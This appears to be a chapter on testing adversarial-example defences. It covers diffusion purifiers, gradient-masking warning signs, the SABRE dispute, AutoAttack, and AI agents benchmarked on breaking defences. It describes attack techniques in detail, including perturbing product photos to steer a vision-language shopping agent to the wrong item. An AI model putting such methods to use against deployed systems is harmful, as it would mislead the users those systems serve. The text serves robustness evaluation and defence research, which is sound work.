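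## Testing diffusion purifiers

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend both used a generative model to rebuild an image before classifying it, and BPDA reduced the accuracy of both. Most new purifiers since 2022 use diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic images through many small denoising steps. Attacking these purifiers takes a lot of computation because of the many steps. Their inventors first reported high accuracy, but the figures fell as testers learned to compute better gradients.

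### From noise back to an image

Most later purifiers are based on DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues published in 2022. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to an image up to a chosen diffusion time, runs a trained network that removes the noise step by step, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

The noise goes in gradually. Step t multiplies the pixel values by √(1 − βₜ) and adds noise with variance βₜ, where βₜ is a small number fixed in advance. All the steps up to time t amount to a single formula:

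xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₜ is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t. As noise replaces the image, ᾱₜ falls from near 1 towards 0.

During training, a network ε learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image. The purifier uses that estimate to go back one step at a time:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

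The last term adds a little new noise at every step. DiffPure treats the steps as one continuous process. Other purifiers use the separate steps shown here, which come from the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM).

### How much noise to add

With ᾱ at 0.9, the formula keeps 95% of each pixel value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker's change of 8/255 (0.031) per value has an L2 length of up to 1.7. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 along the direction of that change, so the change can be about five times as large as the noise in that direction, even though the noise is ten times as large on each value. A change with an L2 length of 0.5 is only 1.5 times as large as the noise in its direction, so purifiers should do better against it.

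More noise hides more of the attack but also destroys more of the image. Nie and colleagues proved that adversarial and ordinary images become statistically alike as the noise grows. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues point out in *NADD* (2026) that this doesn't guarantee that the purified image still belongs to the original class. In their example, which uses a picture of a panda, DiffPure's diffusion model starts to lose the bamboo stick at a noise level of 4, and by 16 the panda has lost its recognisable structure.

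Suppose again that images are points on a line, with one class at 0 and the other at 1. The purifier adds noise and then moves the result to the nearer class. If an attacker moves an image from 0 to 0.55, a purifier without noise always returns the wrong class. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduces that error rate to 60%, but it also causes the purifier to mislabel 0.6% of unaltered images. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rates are 54% for the attacked image and 16% for unaltered images.

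*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off for an AI agent that chooses products on web-shop pages. In the table, the noise level is given as a fraction of the full diffusion process, and the attacker doesn't know about the purifier.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
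| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

Raising the level from 0.3 to 0.4 more than doubled the loss on clean pages and brought no gain under attack.

### Why the usual attacks stall

An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and ordinary software keeps each step's internal values in memory until the gradient reaches that step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried computing one for a 1,500-step purifier in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. With a single CIFAR-10 image, a 16-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

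Randomness also makes diffusion purifiers harder to test. Each run draws new noise, so gradients vary and even unaltered images sometimes get the wrong label. When Du and colleagues re-scored the same 60 attacked images three times, purifying each image once per scoring, DiffPure's accuracy ranged from 48% to 58%.

BPDA avoids the memory problem by treating the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass, but this is a poor approximation for a diffusion model, which redraws fine detail. The table compares BPDA with exact gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks used 100 steps of PGD and averaged 20 random draws per step, and the final score averages 50 purifications of each image.

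| Purifier | Limit | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | L∞ 8/255 | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | L2 0.5 | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| DDPM purifier | L∞ 8/255 | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| DDPM purifier | L2 0.5 | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| Energy-based purifier | L∞ 8/255 | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| Energy-based purifier | L2 0.5 | 73.1% | 41.8% |

A tester who relied on BPDA would have reported twice DiffPure's real L∞ accuracy.

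### Better gradients

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising process. The method needs little memory, but its gradients are approximate. When APGD used these gradients, accuracy with DiffPure was 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim replaced the full denoising process with a surrogate that takes fewer, longer steps, so that the whole chain fits in memory. Nguyen and colleagues list DiffPure's accuracy as 46.8% under Lee and Kim's PGD and EOT test. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which cleans each image eight times, scored 55.8% in the same test. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested this purifier only with the attack that had worked on DiffPure, and designed no new attack for it. In a small test, Räber,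 Aczel and colleagues reduced its accuracy to around 20% using PGD with a limit of 8/255.

DiffAttack, by Mintong Kang and colleagues (2023), splits the purification process into segments and recomputes each one when the gradient reaches it. It also adds a loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images away from their correct values. Du and colleagues argue that this loss and DiffAttack's approximations weaken the attack.

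Their own method, gradient checkpointing, computes the exact gradient in four stages:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Classify the result and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image.
3. Reload the input and noise of the last denoising step, rerun that step, and carry the gradient back through it.
4. Do the same for the step before, and continue back to the submitted image.

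The graphics card never holds more than one step's internal values, so its memory use stays constant. Running every step twice roughly doubles the time. Attacking DiffPure this way took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 minutes for the adjoint method and 4 for Lee and Kim's surrogate. On the same images, the surrogate left an accuracy of 50.6%, about eight points higher than exact gradients did, so it is reasonable only as a first test.

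An exact gradient can still be useless, as the energy-based purifier shows. It comes from *Stochastic Security*, and its network U assigns low energy to natural images. Each of its 1,500 steps moves the image towards lower energy and adds noise:

x′ = x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · z

The derivative of this step is the identity minus η²/2 times the second derivative of U. The original network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. Du and colleagues therefore trained the version in the table, which has smooth curves in place of the corners. They compared its 6.1% with the 54.9% that the inventors had reported for the original, but the original still kept 53.5% when they retested it. The original probably shares the weakness, since the two networks have the same structure, but showing that would require another attack.

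Other researchers changed the attacker's loss. DiffHammer (2024) replaces the average over random draws with a loss based on expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for problems with hidden variables. DiffBreak, by Andre Kassis and colleagues (2025), limits the change to the image using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, instead of L∞, so its results aren't directly comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe both as less effective than their own simpler attack, which combines PGD, EOT and a shortened diffusion process.

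### Scoring a purifier that changes its mind

Some attacks check the label after every step and record a success at the first wrong one. Suppose a purifier mislabels an altered image in 5% of runs. Over 100 checks, the chance of at least one wrong label is 99.4%. To avoid counting such chance errors as successes, Du and colleagues saved the finished adversarial images and purified each one 50 more times. DiffAttack had reported reducing accuracy to 46.9% for DiffPure and 54.7% for a DDPM purifier. With this scoring, the figures were 61.6% and 67.7%.

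Averaging over many runs strengthens whichever label is already more common. In the one-dimensional example with noise of 0.2, a single run is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote over 50 runs is wrong about 90% of the time. Voting also removes nearly all the errors on unaltered images. DiffPure shows the same pattern. Going from one purification to 50 raised its accuracy on clean images from 88.8% to 93.3% and lowered its accuracy under the L∞ attack from 43.5% to 41.8%. Under the weaker L2 attack, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 77.7%.

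Worst-case scoring counts an image as robust only if every run labels it correctly. It suits a system that lets attackers submit the same image repeatedly, since each try draws new noise. Robust accuracy for a random purifier therefore needs to be reported with the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

Yiming Liu and colleagues went further and gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers in advance. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.8% for a DDPM purifier and to 5.0% for a variant with deterministic denoising. Real attackers can't know the random numbers, because the system draws new ones for each image, but the test suggests that much of the robustness comes from the randomness and little from the cleaning.

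### Accuracy as claimed and as re-measured

The table lists the early figures and the lowest later ones. All limits are L∞, and "exact" means PGD with EOT and exact gradients.

| Defence | Dataset and limit | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% (APGD, adjoint) | 41.8% (exact) |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% (APGD, adjoint) | 22% (exact) |
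| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.4% (APGD, adjoint) | 34% (exact) |
| DDPM purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.7% (DiffAttack) | 35.3% (APGD, EOT, exact gradients) |
| Energy-based purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9% (BPDA, EOT) | 6.1% (exact, smooth version) |
| Generative compression (CRDR) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 36.1% (PGD, 10 steps) | 19.2% (PGD, 400 steps) |

DiffPure lost between a quarter and a half of its claimed robust accuracy, but it did not fall to zero as most of the 2018 defences did. Undefended classifiers have almost no accuracy at these perturbation limits, so the remaining 42% on CIFAR-10 is a real gain, though it is an upper bound on DiffPure's true robust accuracy. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so they could be off by eight or nine points in either direction.

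The purifier also needs a diffusion model trained on images similar to the classifier's. When Du and colleagues protected the CIFAR-10 classifier with a DDPM purifier trained on food photographs, accuracy under attack fell to 7.7%. A purifier trained on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, did about as well as the one trained on CIFAR-10.

Purifiers keep more accuracy under L2 attacks, as the comparison between perturbation and noise would suggest. With the perturbation limited to 0.5, DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy against an attack using exact gradients, slightly below the 79.5% that Nguyen and colleagues list for the earlier PGD and EOT test. Hoang and colleagues report that Xiao Li and colleagues measured 60.8% accuracy at a limit of 1.

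These L2 figures come from PGD. The CW attack could use the same checkpointed gradients, with the logit gap averaged over several purifications, but at 18 minutes per 100 steps, 10,000 steps would take 30 hours for one image and one value of c. Running PGD at five L2 limits would take an hour and a half per image and give a rough robustness curve.

### NADD

NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, each denoising step also pulls the result towards a random point near the submitted image. If the point were too close to an adversarial image, the pull would restore the attacker's change. The pull stops before the last steps for the same reason. When Nguyen and colleagues continued it to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero.

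NADD needs at most 38 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could backpropagate through all of them. They ran a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 for 200 steps, with 20 random draws per step, and NADD's accuracy was 59.5% at 8/255. That is the best result for a diffusion purifier under a reasonably strong attack, but no independent team has confirmed it with its own attack. Nguyen and colleagues also want tests against attackers who exploit the noise or the pull directly.

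Their comparison with adversarial training is too generous to NADD. They put NADD ahead because it kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size kept 63.4%. But PGD had already reduced NADD's accuracy to 59.5%. If each defence is judged by its lowest score, the adversarially trained classifier leads by about four points. At an L2 limit of 0.5, NADD leads on the same measure, with 81.0% against 78.8%.

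NADD's claimed ImageNet record of 44.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 was measured with AutoAttack, which was the weaker L∞ attack on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 38.7% for DiffPure, which they also report as AutoAttack results. Räber and colleagues list the 42.2% and 38.7% as PGD results. If so, NADD leads by two points because it faced an easier attack. NADD is still much faster, taking 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 47 for Lee and Kim's purifier.

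### PurSAMERE

PurSAMERE removes the randomness. It searches within an L2 distance of 3 from the submitted image for the point with the lowest expected reconstruction error:

R(x) = E‖z + σ · s(x + σz)‖²

Here s is a trained network whose output, multiplied by −σ, estimates the noise z. If the estimate is perfect, the sum inside the norm is zero. The error tends to be low for ordinary images and higher for adversarial ones. The search reduces σ over 232 steps and always uses the same noise samples, so an image gets the same result every time and the attacker doesn't need EOT.

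On CIFAR-10, Hoang and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.1% at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 63.9% at an L2 limit of 1. Both figures come from BPDA with the identity, the attack that overstated DiffPure's L∞ accuracy by 44 points. Increasing the attack from 20 to 200 steps barely changed the L∞ result, but more steps don't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. Checkpointing would make differentiating through all 232 purification steps practical, and until someone does this, the 69.1% is weak evidence of robustness. Hoang and colleagues say their deterministic test gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy, but an attack can only give an upper bound.

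They also list DiffPure at 42.2% under BPDA, which makes PurSAMERE look far stronger. But DiffPure scored 86.1% in Du and colleagues' BPDA test, and 41.8% when they used exact gradients. The 42.2% comes from Xiao Li and colleagues, whose work Du and colleagues cite among attacks that use checkpointing. The comparison therefore probably uses a weak attack on PurSAMERE and a strong one on DiffPure.

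### Generative compression

Compression models based on auto-encoders can purify images much faster than diffusion models. Older compression models keep the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. Newer ones are also trained for realism, so they fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression removed it.

Räber and colleagues tested several of these models on ImageNet, including CRDR, which has an adjustable realism setting. The table gives CRDR's accuracy under white-box PGD at an L∞ limit of 4/255.

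| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Realism does help. The high-realism version starts with higher accuracy and also keeps a larger share of it under attack, 31% compared with 17%. However, Räber and colleagues used ten steps for most of their other results, and ten steps nearly doubled CRDR's apparent robustness. They rely on those results when they describe CRDR as comparable to diffusion purifiers. Their conclusion may still hold, since exact gradients reduced DiffPure to 22% on ImageNet with the same type of classifier. CRDR takes 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than an hour.

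Results on another model, Hyperprior, show why testers need several attacks. It was trained without regard to realism, yet its accuracy was still 78.9% after 400 steps of white-box PGD. Replacing its gradient with random numbers left accuracy at 79.2%, so the gradient carried no useful information. Räber and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate Hyperprior and used its derivative in BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%. On CRDR, the same technique was less effective than exact gradients. After ten steps, accuracy was 47.6% with the technique and 35.9% with exact gradients. This is evidence against strong gradient masking in CRDR, although CRDR's loss still varies much more erratically than that of the bare classifier.

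The gains also disappear on classifiers that are already robust. Adding CRDR lowered accuracy on all 11 leading RobustBench models that Räber and colleagues tried.

### Attacking a purifier from the outside

An attacker may not need to know which purifier a system uses. Wang and colleagues attacked one shortened diffusion purifier and tested the resulting images on eight other defences, including DiffPure, JPEG compression and a mean blur. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, the images fooled these defences 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack. All the systems shared one classifier, which the attacker knew. The average can hide large differences between the defences, but it suggests that keeping a purifier secret offers as little protection as MagNet's secret weights did. The attacker still has to choose a good substitute, because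 images made by attacking a weak purifier transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

### Web pages read by AI agents

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues moved the test from classifiers to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. The agent sees a shop page with five products and must choose the one named in the search box. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent picks it, changing each pixel value by up to 64/255. People can see a change of that size but still recognise the product. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

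Most purifiers are designed for small images, and shrinking the input to 256 by 256 pixels can destroy text the agent has to read. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking and purifying lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full size lowered it by 4.0 points, so Lin and colleagues used tiles in their attacks.

The aware attacker in the table used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step, and used BPDA for JPEG. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise where the model's attention is concentrated, and its stronger version raises the noise in the rest of the page from 0.2 to 0.3. SSNI estimates a noise level for each tile, and DiffCAP adds noise until the image's features meet a stopping rule.

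| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

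JPEG compression and plain noise lost most of the little accuracy they had left, while purifiers that added enough noise kept more than half of the pages correctly classified. Using SSNI to set the noise level for each image didn't help. For the same loss of clean accuracy, a fixed noise level was 18 points more robust against the unaware attacker, because SSNI's estimate hardly rises when the attacker's change is smooth.

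The attack ran for 60 steps, which was not always enough. On 20 pages, extending it to 180 steps and restarting it once lowered the fixed-level purifier's score from 95% to 80% and Divide-and-Conquer's from 97.5% to 95%. Lin and colleagues report no such check for the version with stronger noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain of the high scores.

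## Telling a real defence from a failed attack

When a defended classifier keeps high accuracy under attack, either the defence works or the attack has failed, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which. But some results can't occur if the attack is working properly. A tester can look for these results without knowing what went wrong, and a reader can often spot them in a paper's tables.

### Results that a working attack cannot produce

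Accuracy under attack should never be higher than accuracy on ordinary images, because the original image lies within every distortion limit and an attacker can always submit it unchanged. A randomised defence may score slightly higher under attack by chance, but a much higher score means the attack is moving images in a direction that helps the classifier.

A larger distortion limit should never reduce an attack's success, because every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a much larger limit should bring much more success, and an attack with no limit should fool the classifier every time.

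For L∞ attacks, a tester can say in advance at what perturbation limit accuracy must drop to chance. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right on more than 10% of images from ten equally common classes. The MNIST accuracy that Kherchouche and colleagues reported at this limit was far above 10%.

An attack that takes many small steps should work better than one that takes a single large step. FGSM follows the gradient once, while PGD recomputes it after every step and can change direction. If FGSM fools the classifier on more images than PGD does, PGD has probably got stuck in a local minimum.

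Attacks that use gradients should also beat attacks that don't, since a white-box attacker is free to ignore the gradient. The simplest gradient-free attack is to try 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Random search is very poor at finding rare errors. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, an example given in the 2019 evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues. So if random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the gradient was misleading or uninformative.

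If accuracy stops falling as an attack takes more steps, the attack may have converged, or it may never have made progress. Against the compression model Hyperprior, for example, 400 steps of PGD did hardly better than steps in random directions.

The two-feature classifier with the eight-level rounding filter shows several of these signs. Its gradient is zero, so ordinary PGD stays at the original input (2/3, 0) and never succeeds, whatever the limit or the number of steps. But random noise with an L∞ limit of 0.7, clipped to the valid range, fools the system in about one draw out of 24. It succeeds when both values fall below 1/14, because the filter then rounds the input to (0, 0), which lies on the decision boundary. A tester who ran both attacks would know that the gradient was causing PGD to fail before finding the rounding step.

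### SABRE's claims

SABRE, a denoising defence by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, was accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. It filters the input more strongly when it detects more noise. It then reconstructs the input and passes it to a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Diallo and Patras claimed SABRE was three times as robust as the best earlier defences. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

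Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found several of the warning signs in SABRE's published results. These were its accuracies on Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken words:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.57% |
| FGSM | 91.21% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 95.40% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.68% |

Every attack raised the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was lower under FGSM than under PGD, and it rose slightly with more PGD steps. Without an attack, the classifier mislabelled 16.43% of the recordings. The 20-step attack was meant to cause errors, but it corrected at least 74% of those mistakes.

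SABRE's MNIST results also included an impossible accuracy for an L∞ limit of 0.5, where the maximum possible is 10%. Carlini's paper gives the figure as about 93%, while an essay for a wider audience, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), gives it as over 60%.

The comparisons with other defences were unreliable too. Diallo and Patras reported that attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier succeeded more than 70% of the time at a limit of 0.3, whereas the usual figure is about 11%. They also knew that ME-Net had been broken in 2020, but used it as a baseline without mentioning this.

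Another example besides SABRE is AI-Guardian, a defence that the same conference had accepted in 2023. Its paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

### Four versions of SABRE

Diallo and Patras changed the code after each of Carlini's first three attacks. Each time, Carlini broke the new version by changing one line. The table shows the remaining accuracy at L∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

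| Version | Carlini's change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Removed BPDA | 0% | 0% |
| With rounded pixels | Added BPDA | About 79% | 0% |
| With rounding inside the denoiser | Skipped the rounding during the attack | – | 0% |
| With no rounding | Reversed the attack's steps | – | 4% |

The SABRE paper said the defence was differentiable throughout, so an attacker could have used its exact gradient. The test code instead applied BPDA with the identity function, which poorly approximates a filter that removes much of the attacker's change. With the exact gradient, the original seven steps of PGD reduced MNIST accuracy to below 5%, and 100 steps reduced it to zero.

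Diallo and Patras accepted this result but added a rounding step that their paper hadn't described. It rounded MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 and CIFAR-10 pixels to one decimal place. Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero, so they wrote a function that was supposed to have a useful one. For an MNIST pixel x, their code simplifies to

r(x) = s(x) − e·x

Here s(x) is 0 below a cutoff near 0.5 and 1 above it, and e is a small positive number. Raising a pixel from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the output from about 0 to about 1. But the slope is −e everywhere except at the jump, so according to the gradient, a brighter pixel lowers the output. Under an L∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so even a tiny e makes every step go the wrong way. Carlini calls this the most extreme gradient masking he has ever seen.

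BPDA corrected the direction. The attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although Carlini had to train the network himself because Diallo and Patras hadn't supplied one. On MNIST it succeeded on only 21% of images. Rounding to black and white does make attacks harder at this limit, and Carlini cites the 2017 feature-squeezing paper for a 13% success rate against such rounding alone. That suggests the rest of SABRE added no robustness, though the two tests may differ in other ways. When Carlini changed the MNIST setting to round to one decimal place, the attack succeeded every time.

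In late May 2024, Diallo and Patras released their own CIFAR-10 network and about 300 lines of changes to the code. One new line rounded the denoiser's input to eight levels, like the filter in the two-feature example. PGD again received a gradient of zero, and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini removed that line to generate the adversarial images and put it back to test them. This is cruder than BPDA, but eight levels are fine enough that images made without the rounding still fooled the network once it was restored.

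Diallo and Patras had said that rounding was essential and that they had left it out of the first release by mistake. But the last version, released on 4 June, had no rounding either, and they said that it matched the experiments in their paper. This code couldn't have produced the published results, because its own PGD test gave 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of the 93% in the paper. Since following the gradient made the classifier more accurate, Carlini stepped in the opposite direction. He didn't establish why this worked. He sent Diallo and Patras the adversarial images, but they didn't check them.

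### The authors' response

Diallo and Patras explained the higher accuracy under attack by saying that ordinary inputs also contain noise. SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so an attack could cause it to clean an input more thoroughly. Even if the denoiser behaves this way, the test is still flawed because, as Carlini replied, submitting the original input would be a stronger attack than any in their paper.

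They accepted the grey-square argument in theory, but said that no particular attack was guaranteed to find such images. That is true, so their figure measures how well the attack searched, not the accuracy the classifier would keep against the best attack.

Their explanation for FGSM beating PGD has more merit. They pointed out that common implementations of PGD keep changing an image after the classifier mislabels it, which can accidentally restore the right label. A tester can prevent this by saving the first image the classifier mislabels, even if that is the original. If the defence is random, the tester then has to re-score the saved images so that chance errors don't count.

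The two sides also disagreed about what an adaptive attack is. Diallo and Patras used the term for choosing the most successful of several existing attacks on each input, and left attacks designed specifically against SABRE to future work. They considered gradient-free attacks and random noise to be outside their threat model, which covered only white-box attacks that use gradients. Carlini objected that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them. Diallo and Patras said they had trained the weak baseline with 7 steps of PGD instead of the usual 40. This explains why their figure differs, but the comparison still overstates SABRE's advantage over adversarial training done well.

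### AutoAttack

One of the attacks that Diallo and Patras ran was AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020 to make robustness tests more consistent. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if the classifier withstands all four:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a loss based on ratios of logits, aimed at several wrong classes in turn.
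- FAB, which looks for the nearest adversarial example by treating the classifier as roughly linear around the current image.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that increase the loss. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

The ratio loss guards against the kind of masking that defensive distillation caused. It divides the gap between the correct and target logits by the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest. If the logits are 6, 4, 1 and 1, with the first class correct and the second as the target, the ratio is (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a defender can't weaken this loss by scaling them up.

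AutoAttack prevents many common mistakes, such as a badly chosen step size or too few attacks. One of its four attacks, Square Attack, also helps detect gradient masking, which is likely if Square Attack fools many images that the other three missed. But those three depend on the gradient that the tester's code provides. Against SABRE, AutoAttack succeeded no more often than PGD, although removing one line of code reduced SABRE's accuracy to zero. AutoAttack also did less damage to the diffusion purifier NADD than PGD with averaged gradients did.

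Any fixed set of attacks may work badly on a new defence because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only against existing defences. To build an adaptive attack, researchers first consider why the standard attacks might fail on a particular defence, then change the loss, the gradient or the search accordingly. Carlini reports that Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, describe it as complementary to adaptive attacks.

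### Dummy classes

A defence can also beat AutoAttack without hiding its gradients. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested classifiers that have a second, "dummy" version of every class. The network learns to label an ordinary cat picture "cat" and an adversarial one "dummy cat". The system then reports both as "cat".

Suppose the logits for a cat picture are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat, 2 for dog and 0 for dummy dog. An attack using the usual CW loss raises the largest other logit above the one for cat. Here that is dummy cat, so the attack might change the logits to 4.5 for cat and 6 for dummy cat. This counts as a success under the CW loss, but the system still outputs "cat". The attack fools the system only if the logit for dog or dummy dog exceeds both cat logits.

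Yu and colleagues' attack, DAWA, maximises a loss that covers both:

loss = α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y′)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

CE is the cross-entropy for the class in brackets, y is the correct class and y′ is its dummy. Their logits are a and b, and c controls how sharply the weighting changes. With c = 2, which is close to the best setting found for one of the defences, the cat picture starts with an α of 0.88, so the attack works mainly against "cat". If the logits reach 4.5 and 6, α falls to 0.05 and the attack works mainly against "dummy cat". Before calculating the cross-entropy, DAWA divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, which reduces numerical errors in the gradient.

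The table shows accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 for dummy classes combined with three forms of adversarial training. PGD and the CW loss used 100 steps, AutoAttack used about 4,900 and DAWA used 1,000.

| Training method and dataset | No attack | CW loss | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 73.0% | 62.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 58.2% | 57.8% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
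| Consistency-AT, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 74.9% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 48.6% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 10.6% |

On the first classifier, AutoAttack left accuracy about twice as high as DAWA did. DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result there within three steps, so AutoAttack didn't fail for lack of computing time. The CW loss was the weakest in every row, probably because it concentrates on the largest rival logit, which often belongs to the dummy.

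The usual warning signs may not reveal this problem, because the gradient is correct for the attack's loss but the loss has the wrong goal. More steps or restarts with the same loss still mostly lead towards the dummy class. A tester has to check how the system turns logits into an answer and write the attack's loss to match.

### AI agents as testers

Language models can already check a paper for warning signs. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the SABRE paper, and asked it for one concern about a particular figure or paragraph. GPT-4 identified both the impossible accuracy at a limit of 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack. Carlini had told it where to look and checked its answers. It was right on both points, though Diallo and Patras objected that generative models often make factual errors and shouldn't judge research papers.

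Breaking a defence takes much more work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents do it without human help. It tested them on exercises from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defences in short, readable code, and on real defences, which use research code as its authors or other programmers released it. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The language model Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences.

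In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in more detail. They started with 211 published defences that had public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers. These papers gave them 51 real defences, and they added 24 exercises. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images within an L∞ limit. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on ordinary images.

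The agent worked in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences the agent got through each stage using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code at the time.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

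The agents failed most often before any attack began, because they couldn't turn complicated image processing into a form that the attack could use. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. When a defence obscured its gradients, the agents sometimes produced a gradient that was technically valid but useless. For example, one agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable step with the sum of the image's pixels.

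The agents had mixed results against denoising defences. All but one reduced the accuracy of a MagNet implementation from 71.1% to below 1%. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent reduced the accuracy of the original SABRE from 99.8% to 3.1%, and that of the third version from 87.9% to 18.6%. No agent broke the second version, which has a reversed gradient. Its 99.4% accuracy on ordinary images suggests that the benchmark used the MNIST version. If so, the test was harsh, because even Carlini's own attack would have fallen short of the threshold on MNIST.

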